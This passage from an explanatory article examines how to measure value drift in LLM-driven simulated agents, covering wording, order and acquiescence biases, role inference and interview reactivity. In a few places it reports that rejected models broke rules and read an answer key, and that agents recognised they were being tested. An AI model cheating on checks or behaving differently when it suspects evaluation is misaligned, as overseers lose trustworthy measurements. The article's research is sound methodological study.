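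Agents assigned to the middle of a dimension failed far more often than those assigned to an end. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the odds of failure were about 29 times as high for agents given a middle position as for agents given survival values. The scoring may have contributed to this, since Atif and colleagues define their rules for agents assigned to an end but do not explain what a balanced agent had to express. Moderation may also be hard to act out. When Yehudai and colleagues prompted models with one of Schwartz's values, the models' answers to yes-or-no statements about politics, ethics and personality changed markedly with the value, but a single strong value stated plainly just before a questionnaire is among the easiest to act out.

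### Removing the demographic details

Atif and colleagues also reran the simulation with 82 agents whose personas contained no demographic details, to test whether the rest of the persona was weakening the effect of the assigned values. Strict faithfulness rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, but only to 39% for Gemma-4-E4B.

With 82 agents, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so chance could explain the improvement for Gemma-4-E4B but not for the other two models. The sampling could also have raised the scores. The researchers chose the 82 agents to cover all the combinations of values, whereas the main sample followed the survey. Agents with secular and self-expression values, a rare combination in the main sample, made up 12.2% of the smaller one. Agents assigned to an end of a dimension matched their assigned values more often, so a sample with more of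 them would score higher even if the demographic details had no effect. Rerunning the same 82 agents with their full personas would show how much of the gain came from removing those details.

Strict drift rose slightly on all three models, to 3.7%, 4.9% and 8.5%, or three, four and seven of the 82 agents. Those counts are one or two higher than the main simulation's rates would predict. The shift from traditional/balanced to traditional/survival still appeared on every model, so the demographic details cannot be its only cause.

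Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, used the same two value dimensions and found some support for the idea that details get in the way. They turned people's answers to the underlying survey questions into written descriptions, which predicted a country's answers to other questions better than personas built from age, education and similar traits. Adding nationality to the value descriptions made only a modest difference. These results were population averages on a questionnaire, so they don't show that an individual agent would express the values in conversation. The descriptions were also much richer than the ones Atif and colleagues used, which gave only a position on each dimension. A long biography may override such a brief statement of values more easily.

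Newer models do not necessarily solve the problem. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three issues, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude-Opus-4.6, then simulated each person. When the researchers supplied the person's actual starting view, five of the six models showed no significant bias in either direction in the final views, though their errors for individuals were still substantial. When the models had to infer the starting view from demographic and personality details, all six produced too few strong opinions, and their final views differed systematically from the real ones. The researchers could detect this because they had asked each person beforehand. With an invented character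 like Ada, the nearest equivalent is to record what she says and does on the first day, before her neighbours could influence her.

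## Can the wording or order of questions look like drift?

While Isabella Rodriguez was planning her Valentine's Day party in Smallville, other agents suggested ideas that had little to do with her interests, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. She rarely said no. When someone later asked whether she liked English literature, she answered, "Yes, I'm very interested in literature!" Park and colleagues concluded that the other agents' interests had shaped her own over time.

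They may be right, but a single yes is weak evidence. The question names the interest and makes yes the easy reply. Suppose a researcher thinks beforehand that there is a 20% chance that Isabella has become interested in literature. If an interested Isabella would say yes 95% of the time, and an uninterested one would say it 80% of the time to be polite, then after a yes the chance is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.80) ≈ 23%.

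An open question, such as "What do you enjoy doing?", could give the researcher stronger evidence. If Isabella would mention literature half the time when she is interested in it and 5% of the time when she isn't, a mention would raise the chance that she is interested from 20% to 71%.

Park and colleagues also report no answer to the literature question from the start of the simulation, so even a real interest can't be shown to be new. They did have a baseline for acquaintances.

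The model itself may tend to agree. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, made their agents too polite and cooperative. The politeness that kept Isabella from turning down a Shakespeare reading could also have led her to say yes to the interviewer. A researcher could test this by restoring a copy of Isabella from the first morning and asking both it and the later Isabella about literature and about subjects nobody had raised, such as astronomy. If both said yes to everything, her yes about literature would not be evidence of drift.

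### Agreement and social desirability

Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for the size of this bias in people and tests five models for it. Braun asked the models questions about legal texts, such as whether a sentence was a definition, and worded each question in several ways. The neutral version offered two options, and the others asked for a yes or a no.

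On the English texts, GPT-4o chose the first option 63% of the time in the neutral version. It accepted that option only 37% of the time when the question became "Is it …?" and 42% of the time when it became "Do you agree that …?". The other four models moved in the same direction, which is the opposite of acquiescence. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

Braun concludes that in English the models favour the word "no" whatever it means. The counts for "Do you disagree that …?" cast doubt on this explanation, because answering "no" to that question accepts the first option. A model with settled opinions would have said "no" as often as it chose that option in the neutral version. GPT-4o said it 43% of the time instead of 63%, and the other models also said it less often than they chose that option. The models seem to have become less likely to accept the statement under every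 yes-or-no wording. Legal classification is very different from playing a sociable party host, so Isabella may still have leaned towards yes, but a researcher can't assume the direction of the bias.

The tendency to agree with survey statements can also differ between models. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) gave two models about 8,000 invented Korean personas each and had them answer questions from a national media survey. On the five-point attitude questions, real respondents averaged 2.83, the Korean model EXAONE 3.03, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 2.54. Kim and Cho call EXAONE's answers only "acquiescence-consistent" because the questionnaire had no reversed items to separate a tendency to agree from opinion. If a provider swapped one of these models for the other halfway through a simulation, the average attitude would move by about half a point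 even if no agent had drifted.

An agent may also give the answer that sounds best. Ada could say on both day 1 and day 15 that she treats her neighbours fairly, because few people describe themselves as unfair. This bias would mostly hide drift. The evidence for it in models is largely indirect, but one experiment is suggestive. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o compared the value of human lives in 11 countries, two at a time. The model chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale, but ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale with no neutral option.

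Khan and colleagues argue that the forced choice largely created this ranking. The neutral answer may instead have hidden a slight preference because it was the more respectable answer to give. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, a researcher who removed the neutral option between two interviews would see the answers change from indifference to favouritism.

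### The answer options

The order of the options can matter as much as their number. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) gave Phi-3-mini, a small model, 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They prompted it to answer as a member of one of ten demographic groups, and reversed the answer scale in half of the samples. After they converted all the answers to the same 0-to-1 scale, the average was about 0.47 with the original order and 0.26 with the reversed order. The gap was between 0.17 and 0.23 in every group. Williams and colleagues think the model favoured options near the end of the list.

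On Ada's 1-to-10 fairness rating, a shift of 0.20 would be 1.8 points. If the researcher had listed the numbers from 1 to 10 on day 1 and from 10 to 1 on day 15, the change in order alone could produce nearly all of the fall from 8 to 6. The bias would cancel if the order were the same on both days.

Larger models' answers also shift with the format of the question. Khan and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions, varying the direction of the scale and whether the model replied with a number or with the option's text. The resulting shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which was 0.114 on a 0-to-1 scale.

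Changing the labels on a response scale can change a model's answers even when the new labels mean almost the same thing. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave models a 120-item personality test three times. With nothing changed between runs, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer all three times on 87% of the items. When each run used different labels, such as "Completely Aligned" for "Strongly agree", that figure dropped to 12%. It recovered to 70% when the model could see its earlier questions and answers. The measure is strict, since it counts a move to a neighbouring option as a disagreement, and the model is old.

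Open questions avoid fixed options, but someone has to turn the answers into numbers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes a method in which a model replies in free text and software places the reply on a scale by its similarity to reference statements. Across 57 surveys about personal-care products, the method reproduced people's rankings of what they would buy at about 90% of human test–retest reliability. Values may be harder to place on a scale than purchase intentions. Asking for reasons can also change the answers. When Khan and colleagues had models explain themselves before comparing job applicants' cover letters, the ratings changed significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions tested.

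### The question and its neighbours

Kim and Cho's survey included a question about using a "short-form OTT service". OTT stands for "over-the-top" video, which in Korea suggests subscription services such as Netflix. They tested the same 1,144 personas with this wording and with a version that dropped "OTT" and named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok. With the new wording, reported use rose from 31.6% to 76.8% with Gemini and from 52.9% to 81.3% with EXAONE. Because many of EXAONE's answers were unusable, its true change could be as small as 11 percentage points. No people took part in the wording experiment, so it is unclear whether they would have interpreted "OTT" as literally as the models did.

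Kim and Cho then tested question order with Gemini. They gave 1,141 personas the 36-item questionnaire three times in its usual order and once with the items shuffled separately for each persona. With the items shuffled, reported use of short-form video rose from 33.4% to 60.1%, and paid subscriptions from 40.1% to 49.8%. Usage rates never differed by more than 2.8 percentage points between two runs in the usual order. Averages on the five-point attitude scales rose by 0.05 to 0.30 with shuffling.

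They also ran the panel with the national survey's shorter 2025 questionnaire. Among real users of streaming services, short-form viewing rose from 69.6% in 2024 to 86.5% in 2025. Among Gemini's personas, it fell from 29.6% with the 2024 questions to 17.1% with the 2025 ones. The same model answered both questionnaires in July 2026, for personas from the same pool, so the change in questionnaire is the most likely cause of the drop. Anyone who treated the two sets of answers as two survey waves would have reported a change in the wrong direction.

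A question's wording also affects which part of a persona the model uses. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the profile of one participant in the European Social Survey, and put 15 attitude questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The persona detail closest in meaning to the question tended to influence the answer most. When the researchers removed the most influential detail, the second most influential took its place in 13 of the 15 questions.

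A question containing the word "fair" is so close to the wording of Ada's persona that it may get the same answer on every date, whatever has happened to her. A question about how she would divide her last sack of flour might lead the model to draw on her memories of the shortage. The answers to the two questions could agree on day 1 and disagree by day 15.

Not every model or question is this sensitive. Sandhan and colleagues found that question order affected Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B, while GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo were robust to it. In Kim and Cho's shuffled questionnaire, the rates for streaming, YouTube and messaging apps showed no significant change. Order doesn't always affect people's answers either. Höhne and Goerres (*Question order effects*, 2023) asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, and found that it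 made no difference which came first. But a model that is robust to one change may still be sensitive to another. GPT-3.5-Turbo was robust to question order, yet its answers changed a lot when the option labels did.

### The QQ equality

Question order affects people's answers in a regular way, and researchers have tried to use this regularity to test models. In 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. For Clinton, 50% said yes when he came first and 57% when he came second. For Gore, 68% said yes when he came first and 60% when he came second. *Open Systems, Quantum Probability, and Logic for Quantum-like Modeling in Biology, Cognition* uses this poll to explain why order effects are a puzzle for ordinary probability. If everyone had a fixed pair of answers, the order of the questions would make no difference.

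For two yes-or-no questions A and B, Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, writes the regularity in terms of

q = [p<sub>AB</sub>(A yes, B no) + p<sub>AB</sub>(A no, B yes)] − [p<sub>BA</sub>(B yes, A no) + p<sub>BA</sub>(B no, A yes)],

where p<sub>AB</sub> is the probability of a pair of answers when A comes first and p<sub>BA</sub> when B does. Each bracket is the probability that the two answers differ. The QQ, or "quantum question", equality is q = 0. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the two probabilities were 0.221 and 0.225. Kang reports that the equality also held closely across 72 datasets, most of them from national surveys.

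The name comes from a theory that borrows the mathematics of quantum measurement, in which answering one question changes the state that produces the next answer. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgment and decision* (2025) explains that the theory's simplest version can't account for both order effects and people repeating their original answer when the first question is asked again.

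A much simpler mechanism can satisfy the equality too. Suppose a respondent repeats the first answer with probability r and otherwise answers the second question independently. If u and v are the chances of a yes to A and to B when each comes first, the answers differ with probability

(1 − r)[u(1 − v) + v(1 − u)]

in either order, so q is exactly 0. Now let u be 80%, v be 40% and r be 25%. Agreement with B rises from 40% to 50% when it comes second, and agreement with A falls from 80% to 70%. A researcher who took q = 0 to mean that order had no effect would miss both shifts.

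Kang tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 18 pairs of questions, most of them from old polls. For each pair, Kang recorded the model's probabilities for the two possible answers to the first question, entered each answer into the conversation in turn, and recorded the probabilities for the second question. Kang then did the same with the questions in the other order. The equality counted as satisfied if q was within 0.02 of zero. Thirteen of the 18 pairs violated it. Kang repeated eight of the pairs with the model given the persona of a survey respondent, and six of those violated it.

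These violations don't show what the model was doing. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the model gave one answer a probability above 99% in most measurements. Swapping the answers' A and B labels also reversed the verdict on four of the 13 pairs that had them. For one pair, q was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other.

The near-certainty is a bigger problem for research on drift than the violations. An interviewer who asked the same question 100 times would get almost the same answer every time and could mistake it for a firm conviction. Changing the order or label might then produce the opposite answer just as consistently.

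### When the bias grows with the context

Asking the same questions in the same order on both dates removes any bias that stays constant, but the text around the questions changes as an agent accumulates memories. By day 15, Ada's prompt may contain many friendly conversations, and a model that continues in their style may agree more readily than it did on day 1. The study of role-play over more than 100 rounds gives some reason to expect this, since its characters drifted towards the model's default personality, which may be agreeable.

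Suppose the researcher asks copies of Ada whether they agree that "fairness should come before profit". With probability a, a copy simply agrees. Otherwise it gives a considered answer, which is yes with probability s. The chance of a yes is then

P(yes) = a + (1 − a)s.

For the reversed statement, "profit should come before fairness", the considered answer is yes with probability 1 − s, so

P(yes to reversed) = a + (1 − a)(1 − s).

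The table uses invented values in which automatic agreement grows from 10% to 40%.

| | Considered support for fairness (s) | Automatic agreement (a) | Yes to "fairness before profit" | Yes to "profit before fairness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 60% | 10% | 64% | 46% |
| Day 15, no drift | 60% | 40% | 76% | 64% |
| Day 15, drift | 40% | 40% | 64% | 76% |

If the researcher used only the first statement, Ada would seem to become fairer when nothing had changed, and would seem unchanged when her support for fairness had dropped by a third. With only the second statement, the error would go the other way. Ada would seem to care less about fairness in both cases, and the real drop would look larger than it was.

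### Parallel wordings and reversed items

Asking both statements makes it possible to separate agreement from opinion. Adding the two equations gives

a = P(yes) + P(yes to reversed) − 1,

and therefore s = (P(yes) − a)/(1 − a). In the last row, a = 0.64 + 0.76 − 1 = 0.40 and s = 0.24/0.60 = 0.40, so the drift reappears. If the two yes rates add up to less than 100%, the agent leans towards no, as Braun's results suggest some models might.

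Many questionnaires use a simpler score, which averages support for the first statement with rejection of the second. This score would be 59% on day 1. On day 15 it would be 56% without drift and 44% with drift. Its direction is right, but automatic agreement still pulls it towards 50%, so the real fall of 20 points appears as 15. The calculation for a and s avoids this but is noisier. With 100 copies per statement, the standard error is about five points for each yes rate and about seven for the estimate of a.

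To check whether a change in answers depends on one phrase, the researcher can write several versions of each question and put every version to a fresh copy of Ada on both dates, reversing the answer scale for half the copies, as Williams and colleagues did. If the versions share a questionnaire, the researcher should use the same set of shuffled orders on both dates. At least one version should avoid the persona's vocabulary. If Ada's support for fairness falls in nine of ten versions, the fall is hard to attribute to wording. If it falls in only two, the wording of those two may be the cause.

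The results for each version need to be reported, not just their average. In Kang's example, the two values of q are −0.56 and +0.92, and their average of +0.18 describes neither labelling. Averaging repeated replies also helps less when answers are nearly deterministic, because 100 identical replies to one wording contain little more information than a single reply. In that case, testing more wordings is more useful than repeating the same one.

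Reversed items work only if the two statements are real opposites. Ada could sincerely reject both "profit should come before fairness" and its reverse because she thinks the answer depends on the customer. In the equations, her answers would count as a lean towards no. Negated questions are also a problem because, as Braun notes, a yes to "Don't you agree …?" can be ambiguous even between people.

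Asking a question in several wordings doesn't remove a bias that they all share. If Ada wants to appear generous, she can endorse fairness and reject greed however the questions are worded. Rewording also can't correct for events that change what a question means for her, such as a flour shortage, or show whether she acts on her answers.

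## Can an agent's answers change because of the role it infers?

In role inference, a model works out which character to play from the setting, the task and other speakers' behaviour, as well as from its persona, so it can take on a role that nobody assigned. After a session under an unreasonable boss, an agent might answer political questions as an overworked employee would, even if overwork was not part of its persona. To a researcher comparing interviews, that would look much like a change in values.

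### The overwork experiment

An experiment from February 2026 produced this kind of ambiguous result. Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had to summarise a technical document according to a strict rubric. They ran 3,680 sessions on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave the agents no ideological prompting, and varied four working conditions:

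- The work was either light or repetitive. In the light version, the manager quickly accepted the summary and gave specific feedback. In the repetitive version, the manager rejected adequate work for five or six rounds and explained only that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric".
- After the task, the agent learned that pay was equal, or that it depended on performance, depended on a coin flip or favoured a human-operated system.
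- The manager was either respectful or curt.
- Half the agents heard that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

That makes 32 combinations, with an average of 115 sessions each. Each agent then rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7.

Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the system's legitimacy. The largest effect was on agreement with the statement "Society needs radical restructuring". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the repetitive work also increased support for redistribution and unions, criticism of inequality, and the belief that AI companies should treat their models fairly. The other two models showed none of these further effects. Pay and treatment made little difference. The agents also wrote tweets and opinion pieces, in which "unionize" and "hierarchy" were the words most typical of agents that had done the repetitive work.

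The average shift was about 2% to 5% of the scale, or 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest standardised effect was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores) of about −0.6. The effect looks large partly because copies of one model answer so alike. If Sonnet's shift was 0.3 points, the standard deviation was only 0.5. Among people whose answers had a standard deviation of 1.5, the same shift would give a d of −0.2. However, Hall, Imas and Nguyen consider their estimates conservative because a few rejected summaries are a mild form of overwork.

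The study compares groups of agents rather than answers from two dates. Every session starts from the same model, so the groups should have begun alike, and the difference between them is good evidence that the working conditions affected the answers. It doesn't show which group's answers changed, since clear feedback and quick acceptance may have raised faith in the system in the light condition.

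### Notes to a future instance

An agent starts each session afresh unless it has a record of earlier ones, and many working agents keep such records in files of advice for later sessions. Hall, Imas and Nguyen imitated this in a follow-up of 320 sessions. They asked agents to imagine leaving a note for a future instance of themselves in a different setting, and to record "the most important things you noticed, learned, or realized during this session". New agents received the notes and did only the light work. On average, those given notes from the repetitive condition still expressed more radical attitudes.

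The notes rarely mentioned politics but almost always described the working conditions. The prompt may have encouraged this. Tips about the rubric are of little use if the next job is in a different setting, and the word "realized" encourages a moral more than practical advice. The requested length of two or three paragraphs also leaves room for a moral. A Gemini 3 Pro agent told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". The same note advised it to "simply execute the task as given" where no recourse existed, so even an aggrieved note can recommend obedience. If an operator had asked only for the formatting rules that the manager had accepted, the notes might have contained nothing that could shift a later agent's politics.

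The follow-up shows that a written account of bad treatment can influence an agent that was never treated that way. Whether this counts as drift depends on how the account affects the agent.

### Changed preferences or a familiar character?

One explanation is that experience changed the agent's preferences. This requires that the agent gave some weight to things like fairness and authority before it started work, that the unexplained rejections changed that weight, and that the survey answers reflect the new weight. To count as drift, the change must also last beyond the scene that produced it. The experiment directly supports only a link from the rejections to the survey answers.

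The other explanation is that the model recognised a character and answered as that character would. Its training data contain many accounts of people who do pointless work for arbitrary bosses, and of what such people tend to think about inequality and unions. A "Worker C" whose manager keeps rejecting good work resembles these people, so the model gives their well-known opinions when surveyed on those subjects. This can happen without any change in what the agent values. A reader raised this objection under the original post and added that material interests and economic dependency sustain political consciousness in people but not in models.

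*How Agents Represent Humans*, a 2026 study of a social network for agents, illustrates a wider theme of agent liberation with an exchange between two agents. One declares that it is no longer a tool, and the other replies with greetings from the "CAP Union", which demands a "Right to Idle and Token Parity". A human owner may have prompted either message, so the exchange shows only that models can fluently write the role of an agent seeking liberation.

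A simple formula separates the two explanations. If a model could play several roles *r*, the probability of an answer is

P(answer | context) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(r | context) × P(answer | r, context).

Under role inference, the context changes the first factor, which is how likely each role is. Under preference change, it changes the second, which is how an agent in a given role answers. Suppose a contented worker rates the system's legitimacy at 4.5 on average and an exploited worker at 3.9. If light work evokes the exploited worker 10% of the time and repetitive work 60% of the time, the average falls from 4.44 to 4.14. That is 5% of the scale, although neither character has changed its mind. (A model need not hold a list of separate roles; it may blend them.)

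Pay had little effect, which neither explanation easily accounts for. A worker who loses money on a coin flip is about as familiar a character as one whose boss keeps rejecting good work, and also has a good reason to value fairness more. Perhaps a single announcement after the task was too weak a cue compared with five or six rounds of rejection.

A more modest possibility is that an agent's beliefs change but its values don't. An agent that has seen a manager reject good work without giving a reason has some evidence that organisations treat workers badly. It might then trust the system less but care about fairness as much as before.

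### What would tell them apart?

The two explanations predict different things outside the original survey.

| Test | If preferences changed | If the model inferred a role |
|---|---|---|
| Questions unrelated to work | Answers shift wherever the same value is at stake, such as in a dispute over a will, but not on matters of taste | Answers shift on anything people associate with the character, including taste in newspapers or drinks |
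| Conduct | Choices change even in later tasks without bosses or workers | Choices change while the workplace scene lasts, then return to normal |
| Neutral retelling of the same events | The shift is about as large | The shift is much smaller |

A researcher could retell the events neutrally by giving a fresh agent a plain record: "Five drafts did not pass. No reason given. The sixth passed." If the survey answers shifted as much as before, the dramatic workplace setting would not be necessary to produce the shift. A smaller shift would be harder to interpret, because the record also leaves out the manager, and being overruled by someone may be part of what changes a preference. The researcher could therefore add a version that keeps the manager and the worker but has the manager accept the first draft. If the workplace vocabulary still shifted the answers, the better explanation would be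 that the agent was playing a familiar character.

The notes follow-up could include the same test with little extra work. Half of the new agents would receive the original notes, and the other half a dry list of the events those notes describe.

An agent playing an exploited worker might well slack off in front of the same manager, and so might an agent whose preferences have changed. To tell the two apart, the researcher would have to look at how the agent acts in later tasks that don't resemble the first one.

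The same tests would be useful in a simulated town. If thieves rob Ada's shop and she then calls for harsher policing, the model may be producing opinions to fit another character, the robbed shopkeeper. If she also became less forgiving towards a friend who forgot a promise, it would be more plausible that her values had changed.

### Does the distinction matter in practice?

Hall, Imas and Nguyen accept that their agents are in a sense "roleplaying", but reply that the practical consequences don't depend on whether the attitudes are genuine. Companies may use agents to decide insurance claims, shortlist job applicants, draft budgets or settle commercial disputes. If repetitive work leads an agent to adopt a persona with different politics, its decisions could change.

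This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the result because models don't have real opinions. But it assumes that the shift in survey answers carries over into decisions, which the experiment did not measure. If an inferred role causes the shift, an operator might fix it by rewriting the job description or clearing the notes, but those steps would do less against a change that persisted across settings.

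The researchers planned to study shirking and sabotage next. In June 2026 the Indian news site ThePrint said their results were still awaiting publication. Further work on conduct has begun. Hall (2026) announced in December, in *Claude goes on strike, and other results from our Fall Grants program*, that grantees had tested AI agents at work.

Rejecting a model's answers can affect its conduct as well as its survey answers. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, without manipulating its internal states. The model showed more frustration on several indicators and broke rules more often, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Here too, the model may have been playing a familiar character, the discouraged student who cheats. A model whose answers keep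 failing also has an ordinary reason to look up the right ones. Jhaveri and colleagues propose testing whether such a state predicts behaviour outside the setting that induced it. The overwork experiment lacks this kind of evidence.

Their result may not extend to other models. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) reports that repeated rejection reliably drew expressions of distress from Gemma and Gemini models but from none of the others tested. But in the overwork experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's political answers shifted more than Gemini 3 Pro's. The shifts in political answers and the expressions of distress may therefore have different causes.

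### Guessing what the study wants

An agent may also respond to the experiment itself. Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that let participants guess what a study is about and so shape their answers. Martin Orne introduced the idea in a 1962 paper, *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*. For one demonstration, he wanted a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it, so he had them add up numbers on sheet after sheet and tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. Many kept going for hours. Because it was an experiment, they assumed the task had a purpose, and afterwards they explained it as a test of endurance or something similar.

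*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) notes that experimental economists treat reducing such effects as a basic principle of design. An agent could easily guess the purpose of the overwork experiment, in which a manager rejects good work, an announcement describes how the team divides its pay, and the agent answers a questionnaire about unions. An agent that supplied the expected result would give much the same answers as one playing an exploited worker. Researchers could distinguish the two by telling agents that the study was about how demanding work builds loyalty. An agent trying to fit the hypothesis would then express more faith in the system after the repetitive work, rather than less.

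Many classic psychology experiments also appear in models' training data. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested how much this matters by running well-known experiments in four versions. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task, and it used either the textbook content or invented content with the same structure. One was Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which about a third of people give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room has given it. In Bose's version, five scripted agents gave the wrong answer before the model replied.

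| Conformity, no persona | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, textbook lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B, invented symbols | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, textbook lines | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, invented symbols | 0% | 0% |

When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it sometimes stated the correct answer and then gave the group's answer anyway, so it had not simply misjudged the lines. A researcher who had named the experiment could have reported a strong tendency to conform, even though that tendency disappeared when the experiment was not named.

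Naming the study also produced a framing effect, in which people prefer a sure option when a choice mentions gains and a gamble when it mentions losses. The gap between the gain and loss wordings in the share choosing the sure option rose from 2 percentage points to 62 with the textbook scenario, and from 2 to 79 with an invented one. The model had probably never seen the invented scenario, so it probably wasn't reciting a memorised result, though it may have known the general pattern. Nothing produced a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a bad project because of money already spent. The name made almost no difference to anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate. The model ignored the number when it knew the true value and nearly copied it when the quantity was invented.

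These results don't show that the overwork agents recognised their experiment. Nobody told them its name, and without a name the models in Bose's study hardly ever conformed. The name may also have worked as an instruction to behave like a participant. Bose has not yet tested whether subtler clues are enough, or whether a wrong name would make a model produce the wrong effect. Apart from the conformity results, Bose's findings come from gpt-oss-120B alone.

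There is more direct evidence from the overwork agents. Hall, Imas and Nguyen found clear signs in some of their writing that they knew they were in a study, and acknowledge that this may limit what the experiment says about agents in real use. It could also have distorted the comparison between groups. Five or six rejections of adequate work, all without a reason, are odd enough to arouse suspicion. If suspicion lowered the ratings by the same amount in both conditions but was more common after the repetitive work, it would create a gap. Suppose suspicious agents rated the system 0.5 points lower, and that 10% of agents became suspicious during light work and 60% during repetitive work. The gap would be

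(0.60 − 0.10) × 0.5 = 0.25 points,

which is within the range that the researchers observed. The sign could also be the opposite, if agents that suspect a test give more cautious answers. In that case the experiment would have understated the effect of the work.

Counting the agents that mention a test would measure the problem only roughly, because an agent can notice a test without mentioning it. Orne suggested another check for human studies, which is to describe the procedure to people who have not taken part and ask them to respond as if they had. A researcher could do this with fresh copies of each model. If the copies predicted that unfair pay and a curt manager would have large effects, guessing would poorly explain the real agents' answers, which barely changed with either. If the copies predicted that only the repetitive work would matter, the agents could have produced the whole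 pattern by guessing.

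## Does interviewing an agent change it?

If the software stores Ada's day 1 interview like any other conversation, the question about fairness and her answer, 8, are still among her memories on day 15. Either may appear in the prompt that produces her second rating and affect that rating. A change in something caused by measuring it is called reactivity. The interview may change how much weight Ada gives to fairness, or only how she answers the next time someone asks.

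### How an interview enters memory

In Smallville, the model scores the importance of every new record in the memory stream from 1 to 10. Park and colleagues' prompt uses brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. A conversation about what matters most in life will probably score higher than a morning of stacking shelves.

The software triggers a reflection once the scores of recent records add up to more than 150. Suppose a researcher asks Ada 25 questions, the same number as in the Smallville interviews, and the model scores each exchange at 7. The scores add up to 175, so the interview can trigger a reflection by itself. At least a quarter of the 100 records that the reflection draws on would then come from the interview.

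The model might then generate the conclusion "Ada sees herself as a fair shopkeeper", which the software would store as a new memory. That memory would be based on what she told a stranger, not on how she treated a customer. The software would probably retrieve it when she is asked about fairness on day 15, because it favours records that resemble the question. The memory could also appear in the prompt when a neighbour asks for flour.

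The Smallville interviews came too late to affect the town. But a study of drift needs a baseline, so its first interview has to come early, when it could still affect what the agents do later.

In their interviews about clubs and suspects, Kaiya and colleagues updated the agent's memories and running summary between questions, so each answer could influence the next. They reset the agent before each repetition, but this did not remove the influence within a single interview.

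Their memory system also deletes an older memory when a new one closely resembles it. If Ada ran on this system, she might tell an interviewer, "Everyone deserves a fair deal, though I have to eat too." Once that answer reached her long-term memory, it could replace the original line of her persona if the two were similar enough.

Measurements can enter an agent's memory even without an interview. For example, Atif and colleagues fed estimates of value change back to their agents. The software stored these estimates with each agent's reflection on its values and whether it intended to revise them, so by its sixth conversation an agent had five reports on how its values were developing.

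The researchers stored the estimates so that changes could build up and be traced. To measure how much the estimates encouraged or discouraged change, they could rerun the simulation with the same estimates saved in a file the agents never see.

### One answer pulls the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how much a model's answer to one question changes its answer to another. The study covered 22 open-weight models and 120 subjects, including foods, animals and social groups. Each subject had six yes-or-no questions, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?", which made 3,600 ordered pairs of questions about the same subject. The main prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey.

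Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and recorded the probabilities for the second. The two conversations were otherwise identical. If ℓ is the log-odds of a yes, ln(P(yes)/P(no)), then

**coupling = ℓ(second question | first answer yes) − ℓ(second question | first answer no).**

A coupling of 0 means that the first answer doesn't affect the second, and a positive coupling means that the first answer makes the second more likely to match it. With a coupling of 1, if the second answer has a 50% chance of being yes after a no, it has a 73% chance after a yes. A 95% chance after a no rises only to 98% after a yes.

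Some coupling is reasonable, since a person who has just called chess a sport should be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. But Armstrong assigned the first answers regardless of what the model would have said, so the coupling also measures how much an arbitrary answer influences later ones. This matters for Ada because her first rating is partly random. If she happens to say 9 on day 1, when 8 was just as likely, that chance answer may bias her ratings toward 9 in later interviews.

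Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. A yes answer leaves different internal activations than a no answer, and part of that difference lies along a direction shared by many questions. Removing this direction left at most 17% of the coupling in every model, while removing a random direction left at least 75% in the 19 instruction-tuned models.

A model's response to that direction is less stable. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the response. An agent's persona is usually part of its prompt, so a researcher who has measured coupling for one character can't assume it is the same for another.

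The second question in these experiments came right after the first, and few of the questions were about values. The experiments don't show how much of the pull would remain after two weeks of simulated events.

### Does it matter who gave the answer?

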